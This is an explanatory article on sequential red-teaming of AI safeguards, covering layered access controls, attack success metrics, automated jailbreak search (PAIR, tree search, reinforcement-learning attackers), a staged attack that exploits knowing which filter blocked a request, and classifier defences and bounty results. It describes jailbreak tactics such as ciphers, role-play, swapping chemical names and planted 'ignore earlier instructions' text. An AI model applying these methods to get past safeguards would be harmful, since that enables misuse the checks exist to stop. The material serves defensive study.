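# Sequential red-teaming of AI access controls, and whether fixing one exploit moves attacks elsewhere

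## What are AI access controls, and what is sequential red-teaming?

An AI access control is any measure that limits who can use an AI system or what people can get it to do. Examples include account checks, a model's trained refusals, the filters around the model, and limits on what software it may operate. A control meant to prevent harmful use is called a safeguard. Red-teaming means testing a system by attacking it, with its owner's consent or for its owner's benefit. In sequential red-teaming, testers attack in rounds, using the results of earlier attempts against a system that includes the fixes the developer has made since.

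Red-teaming comes from computer security, where a red team plays the adversary so that defenders can learn which defences hold. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes et al., 2025) argues that AI red-teaming is a specialised branch of cybersecurity red-teaming. Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018, mainly to look for conventional security flaws. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich et al., 2025) reports that the team had tested more than 100 products by October 2024. By then, much of the work had shifted to getting chatbots and image generators to produce content they should not.

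### One request, layer by layer

Suppose a software engineer wants to fix the security flaws in her company's payment code, so she pastes part of it into a chatbot and asks it to find them. A thief with a stolen copy of the code could send the same message, and no one could tell from the message alone which of them had sent it.

The outermost layer therefore checks the account. It uses identity documents, login details and perhaps an employer's name to shut a person out or lower their access, but it cannot judge a particular question. Individuals who want OpenAI's less restricted cybersecurity access must pass a government ID check and the kind of customer screening that banks use, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Since September 2026 they must also log in with a passkey held on a physical device or revert to standard access.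 Such checks can be coarse. An analyst told IT Brew (2025) that OpenAI's ID check for business customers verified the organisation, not each person in it. OpenAI acknowledges in *Request Daybreak Access*, its application form for companies, that vetting will not prevent all misuse.

The result of the account-layer check determines a user's access tier. OpenAI lists three tiers on the help page for Daybreak, its suite of security products. Standard users can get help with secure code review and patching, so the engineer's request would probably go through. Daybreak Blue, for approved individuals and organisations, reduces refusals on some models for work such as malware analysis. Daybreak Red, for approved businesses, extends this to the strongest models and to authorised attack testing. Approval takes effect only once someone switches the setting on, and some safeguards stay in place even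 for Red users. Anthropic has tiered its access by selling the same underlying model under two names. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the public got Claude Fable 5, with strong safeguards, while a few vetted partners got Claude Mythos 5, with fewer. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) describes the same division for the 5.1 versions.

The model is also a control, because developers train it to decline harmful requests. It can read the whole conversation, including pasted code, but cannot check on its own who is typing. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The test prompts were deliberately difficult, and roughly one in twelve would still be left for other layers to catch.

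Those other layers include classifiers, which are separate, usually smaller models that check requests or answers and block the ones they classify as harmful. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes them as standard on frontier models. An input classifier can stop a request before the main model replies, and an output classifier can block a dangerous answer to an innocent-looking question. Some designs use "exchange classifiers", discussed in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026), which check the full conversation because it can turn harmful even when no single message looks harmful. Running a second model on every word takes time and computing power, so developers also use probes, which are small detectors that work on the main model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text.

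The engineer's request might be blocked, because at Fable 5's launch in June 2026 Anthropic put searches for vulnerabilities in an ambiguous category that its classifiers blocked. It also blocked a "safety margin" of requests that were probably harmless. By the end of that month, blocked cyber requests went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, rather than being refused outright. A wide margin leads to over-refusal, the blocking of harmless requests. At first, nearly all biology questions to Fable 5 were blocked. Anthropic then rewrote the classifier's rules, used them to produce new training data and retrained it. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), this cut the number of diverted biology requests by about 85% in Anthropic's own tests.

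If the engineer is using an agent, a model that can run commands and edit files, access controls also include tool permissions. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends giving a model only the permissions its task needs, restricting it to approved network addresses, running its code in an isolated environment, and asking a human before anything irreversible. The survey calls these controls deterministic because ordinary software enforces them, so they hold however persuasive the text that reaches the model. Refusals and classifiers are probabilistic and will sometimes miss. But permissions restrict only actions, such as contacting an unknown server, so they can't stop a model from writing something dangerous in a chat. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent Codex combines the two approaches by having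 a second model review certain commands before they run outside the isolated environment.

The final layer works after the model has answered. Reviewers and automated systems search past usage for patterns of abuse, which gives them a wider view than any other layer has. They cannot take an answer back, but they can close an account or mark it as higher risk. OpenAI has the model refuse a broader range of requests from higher-risk accounts.

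All of this assumes that the developer runs the model. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model. Users can then remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot fix copies they have already downloaded.

### Exploits, channels and success rates

A publisher of detective novels might have a chatbot that must not give away endings and allows five free questions a day. An exploit is a repeatable way to get past an access control, such as opening a new account after every fifth question. A jailbreak is an exploit that works through what someone says or shows to the model. Asking for a school quiz on the last chapter, with an answer key, would be a jailbreak if the key named the murderer.

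A universal jailbreak is one technique that unlocks most harmful requests in a whole domain. The quiz would qualify if it unlocked most endings in the catalogue. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a test of four leading models by the research organisation FAR.AI, defines "most" as a success rate above 75% in at least one domain, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. Anthropic also distinguishes narrow jailbreaks, which unlock one specific harmful behaviour, and minor ones, which unlock only requests that were very unlikely to do harm.

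A fix is any change made to stop a known exploit. The publisher might filter out quiz requests or require a phone number for each new account. A channel is a distinct route to the model's abilities, such as the chat window, a photograph of a handwritten question, connected tools, fine-tuning (further training on a customer's own data), a second account or a rival provider. Some channels into a model can be much better protected than others. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that one model Microsoft tested, which accepts both text and images, usually refused illegal requests typed as text but often complied when testers laid the same sort of instruction over a picture.

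Attack success rate can mean the share of attempts that succeed or the share of harmful requests for which at least one attempt succeeds, and the two can differ widely. If a tester makes four attempts at each of ten harmful requests and succeeds 12 times, at least once for nine of the requests, the rate is 30% by attempt and 90% by request. More attempts raise the chance of at least one success. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance, fifteen attempts would give a 26% chance. A success rate is therefore hard to interpret without the number of attempts. The security company Gray Swan tested whether text planted in outside material could hijack an agent. It estimated the chance of at least one success within 15 attempts at 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI.

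### Weaknesses, attacks and mitigations

Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a scheme that Microsoft's red team uses in every operation to distinguish an attack from the weakness that makes it possible. The team records the system under test, the actor whom the testers imitate, the attack's tactics, techniques and procedures, the weakness, and the impact that follows. Mitigations address the weakness and come from the product teams, not the testers.

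Their worked example is an assistant that summarises a user's email. The actor is a scammer, who sends a message containing a hidden instruction to ignore earlier ones and display a malicious link. The technique is prompt injection, which means planting commands in material the model processes. The weakness is that language models often fail to separate instructions from data. The impact depends on the link, which might steal data or install malware.

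The scheme matters for fixes because an attack may use several weaknesses, and a weakness may need several mitigations. If the email provider blocks the scammer's exact phrase, it stops one procedure but doesn't fix the weakness. The same team found an ordinary software flaw in a video-processing service, where an outdated component let a crafted file reach internal resources. The service updated the component and also cut it off from the network. No such update exists for prompt injection. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest cleaning the inputs and training models to rank instructions by their source, which they expect to reduce the risk but not remove it. Sinha and colleagues therefore propose recording an unpatchable AI flaw as a class, with each specific attack as a separate entry under it.

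### The test-and-fix loop

In one round of sequential red-teaming, the tester first tries an attack, such as the quiz request. The tester records the exact wording, the model version, the channel and how often the attack worked, since a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. OpenAI's public safety bounty, which pays outsiders for reports of this kind, requires an agent hijack to work at least half the time, according to Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward* (2026). The tester then reports the finding, usually in private, and the developer makes a fix. The retest must check whether the old attack is blocked and search for new ones. For Astra, OpenAI reran the jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and also used its newest automated attackers to look for others. Bullwinkel and colleagues call the repeated process a break-fix cycle and used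 it on Microsoft's Phi-3 models.

A fixed test set run once, by contrast, gives every model the same prompts, so it allows comparison, but testers can't use it to follow up a near miss. The results also depend on how the set was built. OpenAI built one such set by having attacker models write prompts that would defeat earlier GPT models. Those earlier models scored worse on it than Astra did, which OpenAI says was expected. To check whether Astra had learned more than how to resist the attackers it was trained against, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker it had kept out of the training data.

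The same system card reports a harder test with adaptive attacks, in which the attacker reads each answer and adjusts to the model's defences over several turns. The model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of the permitted attempts. This is not sequential red-teaming, because nobody repairs the model between attempts. The test also leaves out the production classifiers, so it measures only the refusal layer.

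### Who runs the loop

Developers do much of the testing themselves, increasingly with automated attackers. Government institutes also test models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation examined Fable 5's safeguards before and after Anthropic changed them, while the model was offline under an export order. Among contractors, Gray Swan ran the hijacking tests on Astra, and the nonprofit SecureBio checked how Astra refused biological requests. Independent researchers such as Timm and colleagues choose their own targets and report their findings to the developers.

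Prize money and program rules both affect which exploits bounty hunters look for. Gray Swan's relaunched public contest offers $300,000 for ways to jailbreak leading companies' models (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). OpenAI has raised its top reward for exceptional critical security flaws to nearly $172,000 (Ticong, 2026, *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties*). OpenAI's public safety bounty accepts ways to evade an account ban, but Help Net Security notes that it excludes jailbreaks, which the company handles in occasional private campaigns.

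Attackers run the same loop but don't report what they find. They probe, keep what works and try again, and they trade methods on forums and chat servers. Developers patch the exact prompts that circulate widely, so Timm and colleagues rebuilt the underlying mechanisms in new wording, as a competent attacker would. An exploit that attackers find keeps working until a tester also finds it or the developer's reviewers notice the abuse.

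### Displacement

Displacement is a rise in attacks on one target or channel caused by protecting another. For example, if the publisher filters quiz requests in the chat window and readers start sending photographs of their questions as a result, the filter has displaced the attacks.

Protecting one target sometimes has the opposite effect and reduces attacks on its unprotected neighbours, which criminologists call diffusion of benefits. A successful attack by photograph a week after the filter was installed doesn't establish either effect. The weakness may have existed all along without anyone looking for it, or the filter may have created it, since Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that mitigations can introduce new risks. Displacement is a change in where attackers spend their effort, so establishing it takes evidence about attackers as well as about the system.

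The same paper describes the aim of practical security as raising the cost of an attack, ideally well above what the attacker stands to gain, so fixing one channel may achieve little if the next is still cheap to attack. In July 2026 Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol with their toolkit, but random search found one for xAI's Grok 4.5 at an average cost of about $58. They warn that people refused by one model could look for another that will help them. Whether a fix lowers the total risk or only moves it depends on how many people do this, which testing the models cannot show.

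## How do testers use one failed attempt to find the next exploit?

Testers look at how one attempt failed to decide what to try next. Suppose a tester asks the detective publisher's chatbot who the murderer is, and the chatbot refuses, explaining that it can't discuss the last chapter. The tester then asks for a short biography of every suspect. The chatbot writes them all, though the butler's stops halfway through the book. Both attempts failed, but the second came much closer, and the tester now knows to focus on the butler.

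*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes most adaptive attacks as a loop of four steps. The attacker proposes candidate prompts, scores the model's responses, selects the most promising candidates, and updates the method that generates them. How quickly the attacker makes progress depends on what they can see. Someone who has the model's parameters can calculate which small change to a prompt would help most. Some interfaces reveal less, such as the probability the model assigned to each word. An outsider attacking a commercial chatbot usually sees only its text responses.

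The responses to failed attempts vary in how much they reveal. A refusal written by the model often includes the reason. A classifier's block tends to produce a stock message, which shows only that something in the exchange triggered the classifier. A partial answer is the most useful failure because the tester can judge how much is missing. If all failures look alike, the tester has to guess what to try next.

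### Search methods and where they stall

Skilled human testers need the least feedback. From one refusal, they can guess what the designers were worried about and then think of a setting the designers forgot. They also reuse methods across systems. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes outside testers who have worked on many of the company's launches and so don't start from scratch with each new model. But good testers are expensive, vary in skill, and can't write thousands of variants in an afternoon.

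Testers can use a language model to turn a failed attempt into the next one. In PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), an attacker model reads the target's latest refusal and rewrites the request to get around it, while another model scores the reply. A stock block message gives the attacker little to work with, and the attacker also tends to keep refining its first idea. Dou and Yang (2026) argue in *AJAR* that many multi-turn attacks stall because refused attempts stay in the transcript and make the target's later replies more guarded. Their system can delete failed turns and continue from an earlier point. Against Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, it raised one multi-turn attack's success rate on 200 harmful requests from 65% to 76%. Of the 47 requests that succeeded only with their system, 36 involved at least one deletion.

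Tree search tests several approaches at once. The attacker model writes a few variants of a request, a scorer grades the replies, and the program drops the weak variants and develops new ones from the strong. This works best with a graded score, because the program has to rank failed attempts against each other. A misleading score may cause the program to drop a variant that would have worked two steps later, or to keep developing one whose replies only sound cooperative.

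Reinforcement learning changes the attacker itself. In Nasr and colleagues' version, a language model suggests prompts and receives scores, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring prompts more likely. OpenAI trained an attacker called GPT-Red in a similar way, and *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that OpenAI's earlier models are highly vulnerable to it. The method needs many scored attempts, and some must score higher than others, because an attacker that always gets zero can't learn which prompts work better. Once the attacker finds a high-scoring trick, it tends to repeat it. The trick may fool the scorer rather than the target, so Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand.

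Some researchers try to prevent that repetition by rewarding new kinds of attempts as well as successful ones, which requires a measure of how different two attempts are. *ATTCK-R* (Rahman, Rohde and colleagues, 2026) does something similar with an attacker that keeps a written library of tactics. After each successful run, a language model reads the whole conversation and adds a tactic only if it differs enough from those already in the library. After a failed run, it records what to avoid. A diverse search can still get stuck, because two prompts can look very different and fail for the same reason. Rahman and colleagues also found that most safety-trained models refuse to play the attacker, so researchers depend on whichever capable model complies.

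### Adaptive tests and fixed tests

Nasr and colleagues used these methods to attack 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the defences' designers had reported attack success rates near zero, but they had usually tested with a fixed list of known attack prompts or a general-purpose attack program not adapted to the defence. Nasr and colleagues instead picked the method they thought most likely to break each defence and gave it a large computing budget.

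| Kind of defence | Share of test cases the adaptive attack broke |
|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching: over 95%; RPO: 96% to 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers: 100%; StruQ: every case; MetaSecAlign: 96% |
| Separate filter models | Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard and Model Armor: over 90%; PIGuard: 71% |
| Secret checks | Data Sentinel: every case; MELON: 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

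MetaSecAlign trains a model to ignore commands hidden in outside material. Its designers reported that the fixed attacks in a standard benchmark succeeded 2% of the time. In the same setting, a search that could react to the model's behaviour succeeded in 96% of cases. Another defence, Prompt Sandwiching, repeats the user's request after any untrusted text so that the model stays on task. The search found attacks that presented the malicious task as a necessary step towards the user's request, and repeating the request didn't stop them.

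Attacks on MELON give a rough idea of how much it helps to keep a defense's design secret. MELON runs an agent a second time with a harmless dummy task in place of the user's request. If the agent takes the same action in both runs, MELON treats the action as the result of a planted command. An attacker who knew nothing about the dummy task still succeeded in 76% of cases, because the search happened to find attacks that worked only in the real run. Full knowledge of the design raised the success rate by 19 percentage points.

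Nasr and colleagues also ran an online contest with more than 500 participants. On a selected subset of the tests, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the participants collectively succeeded in all of them. The search therefore missed weaknesses that people could find. A typical person wouldn't necessarily beat it, though, because the comparison uses the best result from hundreds of people.

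These results are strong evidence that the defences can be broken, but little evidence of what resources that takes. Nasr and colleagues deliberately ignored this question because computer security usually expects a defence to hold against an attacker with ample resources. When attacking the filters, they also let their search use the filter's confidence score, which few real attackers would have. They still consider filters useful for stopping unsophisticated attackers.

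A test can also understate a system's security if it leaves out protections that a real product would have. Rahman and colleagues tested a strong, adaptive multi-turn attack that succeeded in about 90% of runs against unprotected models. When they added one layer of protective instructions to the models' prompts, the success rate fell to 61%.

### Automated attacks on Fable 5 and Opus 4.8

Most of those 12 defences were research proposals. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), a study from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, gives the most detailed figures for commercial models. It first tested Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and Franco added Fable 5.1 some months later. The attacker was an open-weight model with its refusals removed. It ran on local hardware, had access only to the targets' text, and worked through 7,826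 harmful requests on subjects from fraud to child safety.

Franco compared four families of attack. Two of them, tree search and PAIR, use feedback. The persuasion attack rewrites a request once, for instance by appealing to authority, and does not use the reply. The fourth family applies fixed disguises such as codes, ciphers and stock role-play templates.

| Attack family | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
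|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| PAIR (partial runs) | 7.7% | 4.7% | not run |
| One-shot persuasion | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Fixed disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |

The first three rows give the share of harmful requests that the attack unlocked. The last row gives the share of attempts that succeeded, with six attempts per request. Even if every successful disguise had unlocked a different request, the share of requests unlocked would be only about 1% for Opus 4.8 and 0.2% for Fable 5. Old disguises like these rarely work on these models now, but an attacker that reads the refusals still unlocks some requests.

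Successful attacks often needed little refinement. Franco allowed the tree search three rounds of refinement, and more than half of its successes against Fable 5 came in the first. PAIR could run for up to 12 rounds, but its successes against Opus 4.8 were concentrated in the first two. No human expert took part in any of the attacks.

Fable 5 resisted these attacks better than Opus 4.8 because it replied less often and because persuasion was less likely to work when it did reply. Across the tree-search and persuasion attacks, Fable 5 returned text for only 56% of requests, against 91% for Opus 4.8. When the models did reply, tree search succeeded about equally often, at 9.7% and 10.1%. Fable 5 was therefore safer under tree search mainly because it more often returned nothing, which also leaves the attacker without feedback. Persuasion succeeded on 0.7% of the requests Fable 5 answered,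 against 3.1% for Opus 4.8. Results also differed widely by subject. Tree search succeeded on 11.4% of cybersecurity requests with Opus 4.8 and 0.6% with Fable 5.

Fable 5.1 did worse than its predecessor, especially against persuasion. But Franco had switched to a newer attacker model by then, and a better attacker may explain some of the drop.

The reliability of the absolute rates depends on the judging. Franco counted a success only if at least four of five judge models, from five companies, classified the answer as harmful. Only 15.5% of the successes that PAIR's own scorer had reported against Opus 4.8 passed this check, so much of that search had optimized for the scorer rather than for harmful answers. Nobody has checked the confirmed cases by hand on a large scale. The study also left out the monitoring and output filters that surround a model in a product.

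These successes were on single requests, which are much easier to achieve than a universal jailbreak. They are compatible with the results of Timm and colleagues, who looked for a universal jailbreak in Fable 5 and found none. OpenAI worries less about single-task jailbreaks in cybersecurity because a serious attack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model. If an attacker needed a new jailbreak for each exchange, the effort required would rise rapidly.

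### Knowing which layer blocked the request

A deployed system usually has several layers of defense, and an attacker who can tell which one stopped a request can work on getting past them one at a time. For example, a lock with three dials, each numbered from 1 to 100, has a million combinations. A thief may have to try them all if the only feedback is whether the lock opens, but needs at most 300 tries if each dial clicks at the right number.

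In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) built an attack based on this principle. Their target was an open-weight model, Qwen3-14B, with one classifier checking requests and another checking answers. They made the classifiers strict enough to block 15% of harmless requests, which would be too many for most products. The strongest existing attack they tried, a persuasion method, failed on every request in ClearHarm, a set of requests with no innocent use.

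In the staged attack, the attacker finds something that gets past one layer, keeps it, and uses the next layer's responses to look for a way past that layer too. The attacker then combines the parts. This succeeded on 71% of the ClearHarm requests, although the attacker could see only the replies and which layer had blocked each failed attempt. According to McKenzie and colleagues, the API for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 exposed that information at the time.

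They also developed the attack entirely on a stand-in system that they fully controlled, then ran it unchanged on the target, where it unlocked 33% of the requests.

Two defences follow from how the attack works. A developer can return the same message after the same delay, whichever layer blocked the request. Otherwise, a request stopped at the first filter would come back sooner than one the model had already answered. The developer can also use classifiers that differ from any the public can download, so that attacks developed on a stand-in transfer poorly. The 33% result suggests that hiding which layer blocked the request would not be enough by itself.

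Hiding the reason for a block frustrates honest users, who want to know why they didn't get an answer. When GPT-5.6 Sol blocks a request, OpenAI's products let the user retry on a less capable model. OpenAI also describes a safeguard that pauses an answer partway through while a second check decides whether it is harmful. Both seem reasonable for ordinary users, but either could show an attentive attacker that a classifier had reacted.

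### How long an expert needs

 

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, measures how long its experts take to develop a universal jailbreak. Xander Davies of the Institute said in his talk *State of Jailbreaks* (2025) that this time had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months for some models. The Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* likewise gives a 40-fold difference for certain kinds of malicious request. Unlocking help with biological misuse took about 5 hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. The testers eventually broke every system they tried. More capable models were barely more resistant than weaker ones, and Davies attributes the longer times to engineering work on safeguards.

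The 2026 figures are in the same range. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the Institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and that it worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied for the test. The Institute and OpenAI put GPT-5.6 Sol through several rounds of testing and fixing, and the Institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round. OpenAI says these were "often developed within hours", which is too imprecise to show whether Sol was harder to break than GPT-5.5.

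The Institute's testers had information that a real attacker would lack. They could read the exact policy wording and the safety monitor's reasoning, and they saw the classifiers' verdicts in real time. This feedback was even more detailed than the feedback that made the staged attack work, so an equally skilled outsider would probably need longer.

Expert hours may also become a less useful measure as automated attacks improve. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that it says can generate universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. But computing power alone doesn't guarantee success. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours, about 80 years on a single chip, to search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. With the best jailbreak it found, the model solved 10% of the tasks in CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark,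 with the safeguards on and before further fixes, compared with 83% when blocking was switched off.

### Why 500 attempts are not 500 coin tosses

If each attempt independently has a 0.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success passes 50% at the 139th attempt and reaches about 92% (1 − 0.995^500) by the 500th. Such blind repetition can be cheap against a weak target, as with the $58 random search that broke Grok 4.5.

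Real attempts are not independent, partly because some requests are much easier to unlock than others. If one request in ten has a weakness that each attempt finds 5% of the time, and the other nine have none, the average is still 0.5% per attempt. But if a tester picks one request at random and makes 500 attempts at it, the chance of success is only about 10%, because repetition is useless for nine requests out of ten.

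Franco's tree search shows some of this pattern. It succeeded on 247 requests to Fable 5 in the first round. The next two rounds added 230 more, compared with about 470 if the remaining requests had been just as easy.

A tester who learns from each refusal should do better on the 400th attempt than on the first. Once an exploit works, the next success is far more likely because the tester can reuse it. Within a single conversation, though, Dou and Yang found that earlier refusals can make the model more likely to refuse.

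The developer's response also affects later attempts. If the developer closes the tester's account, the 500th attempt may never happen. If it deploys a fix partway through, later attempts target a different system, and what the tester learned earlier may no longer apply.

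## What does a fix block, and what does it leave open?

A fix can block a single sentence or shut down the whole system. Suppose the publisher of detective novels learns that readers are using the quiz trick to get endings out of its chatbot. It could respond in any of seven ways, listed here roughly from narrowest to widest.

| Fix | What it blocks besides the reported prompt | How fast it can take effect | Cost to honest users |
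|---|---|---|---|
| Block the exact input | Nothing: a request for a "test" gets through | As soon as someone writes the rule | Almost none |
| Retrain a classifier on variants | Exams, crosswords and other requests that resemble the examples | After new training data, training and a retest | Some harmless quizzes, depending on how strict the threshold is |
| Retrain the model's refusals | Possibly, new ways of asking for the same thing | Usually with a new version of the model | Some harmless questions about plots, with no single threshold to adjust |
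| Change what the filters can see | Tricks that relied on the old blind spot, such as an answer key that names the murderer only as "option B" | After a redesign | May fall, because context also helps to identify harmless requests |
| Narrow permissions | Every wording, if the chatbot can no longer open the last chapter | Quickly, if it is only a setting | Readers who have finished the book can't discuss the ending |
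| Ban the account | Anything that reader tries from that account | At once | Total for anyone banned by mistake |
| Withdraw access | Everything, for everyone | At once | Total for everyone |

Retesting takes up much of the time. A rule against one phrase is unlikely to break anything else, but a retrained model might have become worse at recommending books, so the publisher has to check the rest of its behaviour before releasing it.

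The widest fixes, banning a reader and withdrawing the chatbot, do the least about the weakness itself. After a ban, the quiz trick still works for every other reader, and for the banned reader if they open a new account. After a withdrawal, the trick will work again when the chatbot returns, unless the publisher has changed something else. Narrower permissions can also leave a gap, because blocking the model's access to the novel's file doesn't remove an ending it learned during training.

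### Learning from one example

A developer fixing a live system often has only a few examples of the attack, so the fix's effectiveness depends heavily on how far it generalises from them. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of this in *Rapid Response*. Attackers had publicly broken many defences within hours of release, so Peng and colleagues proposed that developers watch for new jailbreaks and quickly block others like them, instead of relying on a defence that resists every attack.

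The experiment used six jailbreak techniques, with two versions of each. The defender saw successful examples of only one version. For example, one technique writes the harmful request in code. The defender saw requests written in a Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter along the alphabet, or in the numbers computers use for letters. The unseen version used Morse code. Another technique leads the model towards a forbidden subject over several turns, and its unseen version also disguised the text of each message.

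A language model then generated 1,000 imitations for each technique. It summarised how the example worked and wrote a new jailbreak in the same style for a different harmful request. Peng and colleagues used the imitations to build five defences, including a list of text patterns to block and a retrained classifier that checked requests. They tested the defences on three models.

After one example of each technique, the retrained classifier cut the attack success rate by 99.6% for the versions it had seen and by 93.6% for the variants. If half of all attempts had succeeded before the fix, 0.2% of the familiar attacks and 3.2% of the variants would still succeed, so switching to a variant would make an attacker 16 times as likely to get through.

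The text patterns also cut the success of familiar attacks more than 15-fold, but they lost much more of their effect on variants than the classifier did. Most of the classifier's advantage came from the imitations. When trained on only the original examples, it let through 12% of attacks across both versions, compared with about 1.3% when trained on the full set.

All five defences blocked more harmless requests than before, although the retrained classifier blocked very few more. Peng and colleagues set its threshold to keep refusals level. They also trained it on the same harmless chats they used to measure refusals, so it might do worse on other traffic.

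The variants were an easier test than a real attacker would be. Peng and colleagues prepared them in advance, so they weren't adapted to the updated classifier's responses. They also didn't hold out an entire technique to test whether the classifier could stop attacks unrelated to its examples. A year later, Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to get past filter models in most cases. Those were different filters, but the result suggests that the 93.6% figure is too optimistic for a determined attacker.

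Rapid response also depends on someone noticing the first jailbreak before it does much harm. Peng and colleagues consider it better suited to misuse that takes many exchanges than to misuse where a single answer could be disastrous.

Developers have since put the idea into practice. In 2026 Anthropic trained a new classifier after someone bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. *Rapid Response* also shares several researchers with Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which are trained on imitated jailbreaks before a system is released.

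### Constitutional Classifiers and the public challenge

The constitution in the name is a written list of what the classifiers should allow and block. For example, it allows recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. A language model uses the list to write large numbers of requests and answers, and the developers have these translated, paraphrased and rewritten in the style of known jailbreaks. They use the results to train one classifier that checks requests and another that checks answers as the protected model writes them. To cover a new threat, developers can edit the list and generate new data.

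*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes first testing a prototype through a bug bounty with rewards of up to $15,000. Participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None found a universal jailbreak. One report looked like a success, but Sharma and colleagues traced it to a software error that let up to 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) through after the classifier flagged an answer. Retraining the classifier would not have helped, because it had already flagged the answer.

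The prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. A revised version raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and compute use by 23.7%. It cut the success rate of 10,000 synthetic jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%.

Anthropic then invited the public to attack the system for a week in February 2025. Anthropic's post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got through all eight in the first five days. Four people then did, one of them with a universal jailbreak and another with a jailbreak that Anthropic considered borderline universal. The most successful methods included ciphers, role-play, prompt injection and swapping the names of chemicals for harmless words, such as "water" for the nerve agent soman.

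The participants had two advantages over real attackers. An automatic grader told them whether each answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged throughout. Anthropic says that in normal use it could investigate users who repeatedly triggered the classifiers, and update the classifiers if it found a weakness. The challenge did not test how well such updates would work.

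### Letting the filter read both sides

Sharma and colleagues had already trained the request classifier to block attempts to set up a code between user and model. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) still found two types of attack that got through. In a reconstruction attack, the user scatters pieces of a harmful question through something harmless, such as a computer program, and tells the model to assemble the question and answer it. In an output obfuscation attack, the user tells the model to disguise its answer, perhaps by calling dangerous chemicals "food flavorings".

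The disguise worked because the answer classifier did not receive the request, which was needed to tell what a "food flavoring" stood for. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the separate request and answer classifiers with a single exchange classifier that receives both texts. They did not train it specially for this job, but used their usual kind of request classifier and gave it the answers as well.

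Testers then found high-risk vulnerabilities about half as often per attempt. Cunningham and colleagues define these as attacks that get answers to more than five of eight target questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The wider view may not explain the whole improvement, because the exchange classifier was also a larger model than the old answer classifier and guarded a different version of Claude.

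Reading everything with a larger model raised computing costs by 50%, so the next version used two stages. A classifier that needed little computation screened all traffic and passed suspicious exchanges to a more accurate one. The first stage could raise many false alarms because flagged exchanges were checked again rather than refused immediately. In the final version, the first stage was a probe, which passed on about 5.5% of traffic. For those exchanges, the system combined the probe's score with the second classifier's, which helped because the two tended to make different mistakes.

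| Version | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Real traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Two stages with a probe | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The savings in computing are large and clear. The evidence on security is weaker because testers found so few vulnerabilities. At the first version's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average. If the attempts were independent, testers would still find one or none about 12% of the time at that rate. Cunningham and colleagues also changed the questions and the bounty terms partway through the series.

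Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that refusals fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%, and that the extra computation fell from 23.7% to about 1%. The 0.38% refusal rate is from the early 2025 system. A later build of the old design, used for the comparison in the table, refused only 0.073% of traffic, so the redesign itself cut refusals by about a third. The final version refused slightly more than the two before it.

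Bounty hunters found no universal jailbreak in either two-stage version. Experts working outside the bounty found some in the earlier of the two, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools. So if a large group of paid testers finds no exploit, that is only weak evidence that none exists.

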